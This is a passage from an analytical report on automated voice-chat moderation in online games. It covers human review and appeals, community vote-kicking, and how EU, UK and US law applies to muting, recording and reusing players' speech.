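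A person should decide on a permanent ban before it takes effect, and should consider more than one clip. Under Activision's policy, a permanent ban can cover past, present and future Call of Duty games, and in some cases the player can no longer buy them. Such a ban harms an innocent player far more than being muted for a few matches does. If the speaker is already muted, imposing the ban within seconds instead of a day adds little.

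Human judgement is not enough by itself, though. Bradshaw and Jackson recount how, in 2004, the moderators of the online game Star Wars Galaxies banned every player whose character held counterfeit currency. Many had received it in ordinary trade, and the moderators could not tell them from the cheaters.

### The cost of waiting for a person

The main objection to human approval is that the target has to endure the abuse while waiting for a decision. At Take-Two, a person took part in handling every player report in 2025. The median time to action was 38.5 hours for bullying, threats and harassment, and 24 hours for hate speech. By then the match was long over, and the offender could have played many more.

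Human review can be much faster than that. Roblox reported that it also handled none of its 409,852 EU notices of illegal content by automated means alone, and its median time was under an hour. Worldwide, Roblox reports a median of ten minutes for acting on such notices, which is still a long time to listen to someone shouting racist abuse.

This is a convincing argument against requiring a person to approve every mute. It is a much weaker argument for automatic bans, because the system can protect the target with a temporary mute while a person considers the ban, as in Olaizola Rosenblat's scenario. This burdens speakers whom the system mutes by mistake, but a company can limit that burden by making the mute expire unless a reviewer confirms it by a deadline. A mute doesn't stop other abuse, such as sabotaging the target's game or following her avatar, so in those cases the system may need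 to separate the players or remove the abuser from the match.

In October 2026 NetEase, the developer of Marvel Rivals, announced harsher penalties for abuse in text and voice chat. GamesRadar+ reported that the penalties depend on the nature and severity of the offence and on the player's record, with "significantly harsher penalties" for severe or repeated offences. These criteria determine the size of the penalty but not who has to approve it. Because a player's record now counts, NetEase has more reason than before to check old flags for false alarms when it imposes a heavy penalty.

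### What human reviewers can add

Review takes time and can distress the people who do it. Bradshaw and Jackson note that game companies have small safety teams, often spread across several games, and that moderators face disturbing material and harassment from players. They write that people usually cannot give every problem a meaningful amount of time.

A company can satisfy a rule that requires human involvement even if its moderators don't examine reports closely. Take-Two counts a player report as involving a person if a moderator took part at any point, including the first sorting. It took 7.3 million enforcement actions on 8 million reports, or 91 for every 100 reports. In the Modern Warfare II study, moderators considered only about 8% of the reports they reviewed actionable. This gap shows why "a human was involved" is not a useful measure by itself. It does not prove that Take-Two's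 moderators were careless, because several players may have reported the same offence and the two companies may count differently.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine. If 98% of ToxMod's escalated cases are actionable, as Pappas claims, a moderator who approved 1,000 cases without listening would make only 20 mistakes. Suppose a more careful moderator caught half of the 20 wrong flags but also rejected 1% of the 980 correct ones. That moderator would spare ten innocent players and let about ten offenders go. Careful review would improve the result only slightly, unless punishing an innocent player is much worse than missing an offender, as it is with a permanent ban but probably not with a short mute.

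Deferring to the AI does far more harm when its flags are unreliable. A moderator who approved every flag from Roblox's open classifier would penalise 590 innocent speakers in every 1,000 cases, given the 41% precision calculated earlier. A tired moderator might do this if most of the clips sounded vaguely hostile.

There seems to be no published measure of how often moderators of game voice chat overrule a flag. A company could measure how readily they accept wrong flags by adding flagged clips it knows to be harmless to the queue and counting how many flags they uphold. It could also hide the machine's score until the moderator has made a decision. Roblox already gives moderators examples labelled by its policy experts to check that they decide correctly. This tests whether they know the rules, but not necessarily whether they would overrule a flag they thought was wrong.

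Moderators also disagree with one another. Roblox has several people label the same examples and treats agreement of at least 80% as a sign that they can decide consistently. If agreement is lower, it reconsiders the policy or the training. If two moderators agreed on exactly 80% of cases, the outcome of one case in five would depend on which of them received it.

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. In Olaizola Rosenblat's scenario, the moderator receives a recording and a transcript of the flagged segment. To judge "I know where you live", the moderator would also need to know whether the players joined the match together, what they had said earlier and how the listener replied. Rocket League, a car football game owned by Epic Games, lets players report a whole conversation, so a reviewer can hear some of this context.

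Roblox keeps recordings with no reported or detected violation for seven days, but EU users have six months to appeal. If a player appeals after three months, Roblox may still have the flagged clip but not the harmless conversations from other evenings that would show the player and the other speaker were friends. Saving the surrounding conversation with each flag would help, but Roblox would keep more speech from people who had done nothing wrong.

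### How often appeals succeed

Roblox and Take-Two publish appeal results, but neither gives a separate reversal rate for voice penalties. Activision's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Report 2025* provides separate data files for Activision, Blizzard and King. The table compares the available totals with the European Commission's figure for appeals to online platforms across the EU.

| Appeals | Number | Reversed, fully or partly | Median time |
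|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox, removal of content (EU, 2025) | 374,241 | 32% | Under 1 hour |
| Roblox, account suspension or termination (EU, 2025) | 2,755,763 | 10.7% | Under 1 hour |
| Take-Two, action against a player (2025) | 17,331 decided | 1.8% | 63.3 hours for all appeals |
| All platforms (EU, since the law applied) | 165 million | 30% | Not given |

These rates don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong. Many innocent players never appeal, and some guilty ones appeal because they have nothing to lose. Roblox also considers a user's reason for appealing and past behaviour, so it may reverse some correct decisions out of leniency. Take-Two's low rate could mean that its decisions are accurate or that its reviewers rarely change their minds.

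The difference in speed is easier to interpret. An appeal that takes less than an hour can end a mistaken 48-hour suspension almost at once, whereas one that takes 63.3 hours is decided only after the suspension has ended. EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but Roblox's cases took a median of 43 days, too long to help with most temporary suspensions. These bodies upheld 62 of Roblox's decisions, reversed 26 and partly reversed one.

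Activision's general policy offers much less. It lets players appeal only permanent bans, not temporary bans or mutes, although Çakır had advised players with voice suspensions to appeal through the company's website. Activision says it usually answers within eight hours, but will overturn a permanent ban only if someone had hacked the account. Players therefore can't win an appeal on the grounds that the software got their words wrong or a moderator misunderstood a joke. Account holders are also responsible for whatever happens on their accounts, even if a sibling was playing. Players in the EU have broader rights under EU law to challenge such decisions.

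Limiting appeals also leaves a company with less information about its mistakes. When Roblox overturns a decision, it adds the example to the data it uses to improve its systems. If Activision accepts only appeals from users who say their account was hacked, it will learn about stolen accounts but will have to find most of its mistakes in judging speech through its own checks.

### Letting the people in the room decide

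Players who witness the abuse can act without waiting for the company. VRChat lets them start a vote to remove someone. *Democratic Moderation* (Chen, Wu and Jacucci, 2025) examines how users of VRChat's Reddit forum discuss this tool. Users valued vote-kicking because it works immediately and clearly shows that the group rejects the behaviour. They used it against misconduct, but also to enforce their groups' own rules.

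Vote-kicking can also let a group act on its prejudices against an outsider. Suppose nine people are in a room and removing someone requires a majority of everyone present. Five friends can remove any of the other four, who don't have enough votes to remove one of the friends. If one of the friends harasses a stranger, the stranger's best option is still to leave.

Indifference can also protect a harasser. If three of the nine people ignore the vote, five of the remaining six have to agree. Some will have arrived after the incident or heard only one side. Chen and colleagues found that apathy and a lack of informed discussion made votes less effective, and they suggest adjusting the voting threshold and teaching users how the tool works. A lower threshold would help a target whom others ignore, but would also make it easier for a small group to abuse the vote.

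The study draws on forum posts, which overrepresent people with strong feelings about vote-kicking. It can show how votes go wrong, but not how often they remove the right person. If VRChat kept recordings of votes, it could measure this by having moderators review a random sample.

Community moderators know local norms better than a distant reviewer, and unlike voters they can take responsibility for a decision. The research that Chen and colleagues review, mostly on text platforms, also found that volunteers face heavy workloads and emotional strain, and that members may suspect them of favouritism when they don't explain their decisions. In VR, moderators also have to be present. Sabri and colleagues, who studied 100 events on three VR platforms and interviewed 11 moderators, observed potentially harmful behaviour at 45% of the events. A moderator who visits only after a complaint will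 miss much of it.

Players can also influence the rules without judging individual cases. In the space game EVE Online, they elect a council to represent them to the developer. A body like this could help a studio decide what counts as banter, and moderators could then apply one standard to everyone. It would still need to hear from players in the minority and from people who have left because of abuse.

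Many VR apps lack the staff or tools for any of this. In a 2024 study of users and developers, S.B., Sabir and Das found that users wanted live moderation and a way to track offenders across apps, while developers cited technical, financial and legal obstacles. A small studio that buys a detector still needs someone to review its flags and answer appeals. If offenders were tracked across apps, a false alarm in one game could count against a player in all the others.

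## What the law requires, permits and forbids

EU, UK and US law all generally permit a game company's software to mute a player's voice chat for 48 hours because a classifier scored "I know where you live" as a threat, even if nobody has listened to the clip. The laws differ on what the company must do for the player afterwards and on whether it was allowed to monitor the voice chat.

### Reasons and complaints in the EU

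The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users say, so a game can offer voice chat in the EU without a detector. If it uses one, Article 14 requires its terms to explain the automated moderation and any human review. A service aimed mainly at children must explain this in words they can understand.

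Article 17 covers the mute itself, because it applies whenever a company suspends all or part of a service, however briefly, over what a user has provided. The company must give its reasons by the day the restriction begins. For the 48-hour mute, the notice could read: "We have muted your voice chat in all regions until 18:40 on Thursday. Our software detected a threat in what you said at 18:38 today and imposed the mute without human review. Rule 4 forbids threats. You can complain to us, go to an independent dispute body or go to court."

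The reasons must also be as precise as reasonably possible, and "toxic behaviour" would hardly meet that standard. A warning that comes with no restriction does not require a statement.

Under Article 20, players have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Software can impose the mute, but the company may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Someone who notified the company of illegal speech, such as its target, can use the same procedure if the company decided not to act. The Act requires a timely answer but sets no deadline, so a company could lawfully decide some complaints about a 48-hour mute after the mute has ended.

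Small companies, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, are exempt from some of these duties. A studio that belongs to a large group usually does not qualify.

| Duty | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Explain automated moderation in the terms | Yes | Yes |
| State the reasons for a mute | Yes | Yes |
| Report yearly on automated tools, including their accuracy and possible error rate | No | Yes |
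| Run a complaint system with human involvement | No | Yes |
| Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | No | Yes |

Article 15, which covers the yearly reports, does not require a separate error rate for voice.

These duties may not all apply to live speech. The duty to state reasons covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request, and a voice channel that only passes speech along stores nothing. The duties in the last two rows cover online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. According to the Act's introductory text, private messaging between people whom the sender chooses falls outside this group, but open channels can fall within it. Voice chat among a team of strangers is closer to an open channel than chat among a party of friends. Many games also host players' profiles or creations, which makes them hosting services for at least that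 part. A studio in doubt would be wise to send the notice anyway, since doing so takes little effort.

### When a penalty is serious enough for the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

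A ten-second mute will almost never be significant in this sense. A 48-hour mute rarely will be, though it might be for a professional player or coach who earns a living by talking to teammates. A permanent ban from games that somebody has paid for is a much stronger case. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. But losing work is more serious than losing access to a game, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter for players.

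The rule may still apply even if a moderator approves every decision. Later in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. By analogy, if a studio's moderators nearly always followed a detector's score when banning people, a court might treat the score as the decision.

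Article 22 of the GDPR makes no exception for small companies, so a studio that doesn't need a complaint system under the Digital Services Act may still have to offer human review to a player its software has permanently banned. The UK relaxed its own version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies fully automate a wider range of significant decisions but keeps the right to human intervention.

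### Shouting and anger under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data can include measurements of a voice. A model that infers anger from a transcript alone falls outside the definition. According to the Act's introductory text, a model that detects a raised voice or a whisper also falls outside it, unless the model uses this to infer an emotion.

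In voice moderation, detecting that a player is shouting is not emotion recognition, but concluding from the shouting that the player is angry probably is. Morrier and colleagues report that ToxMod's inputs include both volume and emotion, so it may or may not count as emotion recognition.

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An ordinary online match is not a workplace or a school, but an employer that holds meetings in social VR, or a school that teaches there, would need to be careful about an AI moderator that analyses tone of voice. The Act allows emotion recognition in other settings. Since 2 August 2026 a company that uses it has had to tell the people exposed to it, clearly and no later than the first time it is used on them, so a sentence deep in the terms of service may not be enough.

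The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

### What Ofcom expects for live voice

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers speech as well as text and images, but it exempts live conversations between two users who exchange only sound. The Act therefore applies to a five-player team channel but not to an audio-only call between two friends. A conversation between two people in VR is harder to classify because their avatars' gestures may count as additional content.

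Companies have to assess the risks of each feature, including voice chat, and reduce them. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has issued codes of practice on how to do this. They took effect in March 2025 for illegal content and July 2025 for content harmful to children. They recommend easy ways to report abuse, quick action once a company knows about illegal content and, on many larger services, controls for blocking and muting other users. The automated detection in the first code on illegal content targeted known images of child abuse and links to them. Neither code, as first issued, recommended that games run a classifier on live speech.

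The Act also bars Ofcom from recommending, in its codes, automated analysis of content that users communicate privately, which probably includes speech in a party channel among friends. Real-time voice moderation in the UK is thus largely a company's own choice. But a company whose game has no detector and no recordings will find it hard to judge a report about what a player said. And Ofcom can fine companies that fail in their duties up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

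A muted player's rights depend on the reason for the mute. If the company muted the player because it considered "I know where you live" an illegal threat, it has to let the player complain about the restriction. The player has a weaker claim if the company muted them for swearing that only its own rules forbid.

### Recording voices in the United States

American law gives muted players much less protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable. No general federal law requires them to explain a mute or hear an appeal. Companies take a greater legal risk by recording and analysing speech than by muting the speaker.

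The federal Wiretap Act generally allows intercepting a conversation if one participant has consented, so one player's acceptance of the game's terms may be enough. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A conversation in a lobby full of strangers is hard to call confidential, especially if the game has announced that it records voice chat, but a private party chat is more likely to qualify.

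In 2023 Activision told players who did not want moderation that they could turn off in-game voice chat. This option helps to show that account holders who leave voice chat on have consented, but not that other people in the room have. The microphone may pick up a player's brother, for example, who has never seen the terms.

Using an outside vendor adds another risk. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon complained that Google's software had analysed their calls without their consent. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case continue because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI, whether or not it had done so. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law. A game's voice moderation vendor could face the same argument if it can train its models on players' conversations.

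Illinois's biometric privacy law, the best known of its kind, requires written notice and consent before a company collects a voiceprint. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An ordinary recording is not a voiceprint, but measurements taken from it might be. In 2022 a federal judge allowed a customer to pursue McDonald's over a drive-through voice assistant that had allegedly extracted features such as pitch to identify people. A company has a good defence if its detector only scores clips for abuse, because the detector does not identify anyone. It would lose that defence if its system recognised banned players by their voices when they opened new accounts.

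The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts a recording of a child's voice as personal information. The FTC makes an exception for a recording that a company uses only to carry out a child's spoken request and then deletes at once. Moderation doesn't fit this exception, because the child hasn't made a request and the company may keep flagged clips. Roblox avoids part of the problem by barring children under 13 from voice chat, but this works only if it gets users' ages right.

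In December 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $275 million to settle FTC allegations that Fortnite violated COPPA. The FTC also objected that the game turned on live voice and text chat by default while matching children and teenagers with strangers, and that some of them had been threatened and harassed. The settlement requires Epic to keep chat off for children and teenagers unless a parent or teenage user turns it on. It does not regulate how well Epic detects abuse. Courts do not seem to have decided yet how wiretap or biometric law applies to automatic moderation of game voice chat.

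### Stopping children from talking to strangers

In June 2026 the UK government considered applying a stricter version of this approach to every game. Niche Gamer's *UK looks to ban children from using voice chat in games* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, then the online safety minister, was considering new limits on contact between children and adults they don't know. The government announced the restriction on 15 June, along with a ban on social media for under-16s.

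According to the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, games will have to restrict strangers' contact with under-16s and turn off communication with strangers by default for players aged 16 and 17. On 2 November Ian Murray, the online safety minister, told MPs that games could still pair children with strangers, but "without the ability to talk to strangers in a gaming context", as quoted in *UK gaming restrictions will put in-game chat behind age gates* (Gamer's Voice, 2026).

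The restriction was still a proposal on 1 December, according to Gamer's Voice's *Briefing on proposed game chat ban* (2026). Ministers can impose it without a new Act because the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets them restrict children's access to online functions through secondary legislation (Osborne Clarke, *Online Safety*).

It is less clear when they will do so. The fact sheet promises the first regulations by the end of 2026 and changes in spring 2027. But in July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) said the first regulations would cover social media and others would follow within a year. Games may therefore have until well after spring 2027.

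Gamer's Voice, which campaigns against the plan, objects that everyone would have to prove their age before using chat and that young players could become isolated. The age checks may be less of a burden than it fears. The government expects many adults to avoid a new check on social media because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached, and games could use similar evidence.

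The harm to young players is harder to avoid. If one in 1,000 clips of strangers' speech contained abuse, the rule would remove 999 harmless clips for each abusive one, including warnings to teammates about an approaching enemy. The rule would also have to block speech in both directions, because a 14-year-old who can hear strangers but can't speak to them can't object to abuse and is no better protected from it.

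Australia's experience with Roblox shows why a limit on voice chat is not enough by itself. Roblox had already agreed to block voice chat between adults and 13- to 15-year-olds there, according to eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming*. Yet when eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, tested the platform in 2026, it found other ways for adults to reach children:

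- Adults could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent.
- Adults and children could reply to each other's posts on forums outside the games.
- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including interests, and the child had no way to hide it.

Roblox maintained that it was meeting its legal obligations, but in August it gave eSafety a court-enforceable undertaking to stop adults from contacting children they don't know without parental consent, make children's accounts private by default and tell users what happened to their complaints. It had three months to make the changes. It also has to pay for an outside audit of its safety measures, including its age estimates. This is the first audit that eSafety has required under Australia's Online Safety Act. None of the four findings concerns the detection of abusive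 speech, so they do not show whether Roblox's voice classifier works well in Australia.

All these restrictions depend on knowing who is a child. Epic says that Fortnite keeps voice and text chat off for players under 16 until a parent consents, according to ScreenHub's *Australian eSafety Commissioner targets Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite & Steam*. But The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026) reports that the game relies on players to declare their own age. A 12-year-old who enters a false year of birth can use chat without a parent's consent.

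### Turning chat off for everyone

In September 2025 Roblox suspended in-game chat in Middle Eastern countries including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, under an agreement with telecoms regulators (The National, *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East*, 2025). The suspension followed concern that predators could use chat to groom children, and Roblox described it as temporary. Chat was still off throughout the UAE more than 14 months later, according to *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026).

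The regulators' role only partly explains why Roblox kept some chat services disabled in most of the region. In June 2026 the company gave seven reasons, of which four were technical, two concerned safety and one was regulatory, according to Ibrahim's *New children's accounts link content and communication to real age* (2026), an article in Arabic.

*Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (The National, 2026) describes Roblox's three layers of chat moderation. The first blocks known words and phrases, the second looks for harassment using models trained on past messages and reports, and the third uses large language models to judge intent over time. Roblox's Matt Kaufman said the third layer was especially difficult in Arabic. The company wants models built for Arabic that can handle its dialects.

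Roblox has set itself a loose standard for turning chat back on. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off"* quotes the company as saying that its English technology detects 98% of attempts to share personal information, and that chat will stay off in most of the region until the Arabic technology is "closer to the maturity" of the English models. The 98% figure is recall on one kind of violation, and doesn't measure how many harmless messages the system blocks or how well it detects threats and insults. Roblox hasn't said what the Arabic figure is or how high it has to be.

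Roblox's open voice classifier also has low recall in Arabic, so turning chat off protects Arabic speakers from abuse that the software would miss. A Roblox executive defended this as general policy at a security conference in Dubai in November, saying that the company disables features when it lacks effective tools to review them (Fouda, 2026, *Parents confront Roblox executive at World Police Summit over child safety*).

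The policy is defensible for a platform with so many children, but the users who lose chat cannot control how soon the tools improve. A shutdown is also easier for the company than building good Arabic moderation. Regulators should therefore ask for a public target and a date, because a temporary measure can easily become permanent without them.

When a game turns off voice chat, players can still talk on another service. The law firm Linklaters observed in *Addressing online harms in real-time*, its note on Call of Duty's use of ToxMod, that some developers had already turned off voice chat and left players to use platforms such as Discord. This may work well for friends, but a child whom a stranger invites to a private server could be in more danger there than in a moderated channel in the game.

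### Reusing recorded speech

Under the GDPR, a company that records voice chat for moderation can generally use the recordings for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with moderation or the person consents. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would reasonably expect and how the new use could affect them. Training a safety classifier on voice chat, as Roblox does, is close to the original purpose, but teaching a computer-controlled character to talk like the players is not.

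*Activision Patent Trains NPC Trash Talk on Player Voice Chat* (Mercer, 2026) describes an Activision patent filing for a system that would analyse recorded conversations between players and make computer-controlled opponents and teammates trash-talk like them. The filing names Discord and TeamSpeak, voice services that Activision does not own, as possible sources of audio. The press coverage does not explain how Activision would collect the recordings or obtain consent. A patent does not show that a product exists, and there is no confirmation that Activision plans to use the system in a game or has trained anything on players' voices.

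If it did, consent to moderation would be a poor basis for the training, because a player who accepts monitoring so the company can stop abuse has not obviously agreed to supply lines for a character. Using audio from Discord would be even harder to justify, because people in a private channel may never have accepted Activision's terms, and some might not play its games. In California and other states that require everyone's consent, each person in the channel could have a claim if Activision recorded a confidential conversation without it.

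Further limits apply to children's recordings. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, for too long and had failed to honour parents' requests to delete data. The FTC noted that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. The settlement bars Amazon from improving its products with voice recordings that users have asked it to delete. In 2025 the FTC revised its COPPA rules to require separate parental consent before a company gives children's data to another company for training AI. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the new rules.

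Some reuse serves a clearer public interest. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. US law permits a company to hand over the contents of communications in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Players are also more likely to expect a company to report a murder threat than to use their jokes as dialogue for a computer-controlled soldier.

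Activision would also have to keep abuse out of the character's training data. If 3.1% of the clips contained violations, as in Roblox's English test, a filter with that classifier's error rates would remove about two-thirds of the violating clips. Around 1% of the remaining clips would still break the rules.
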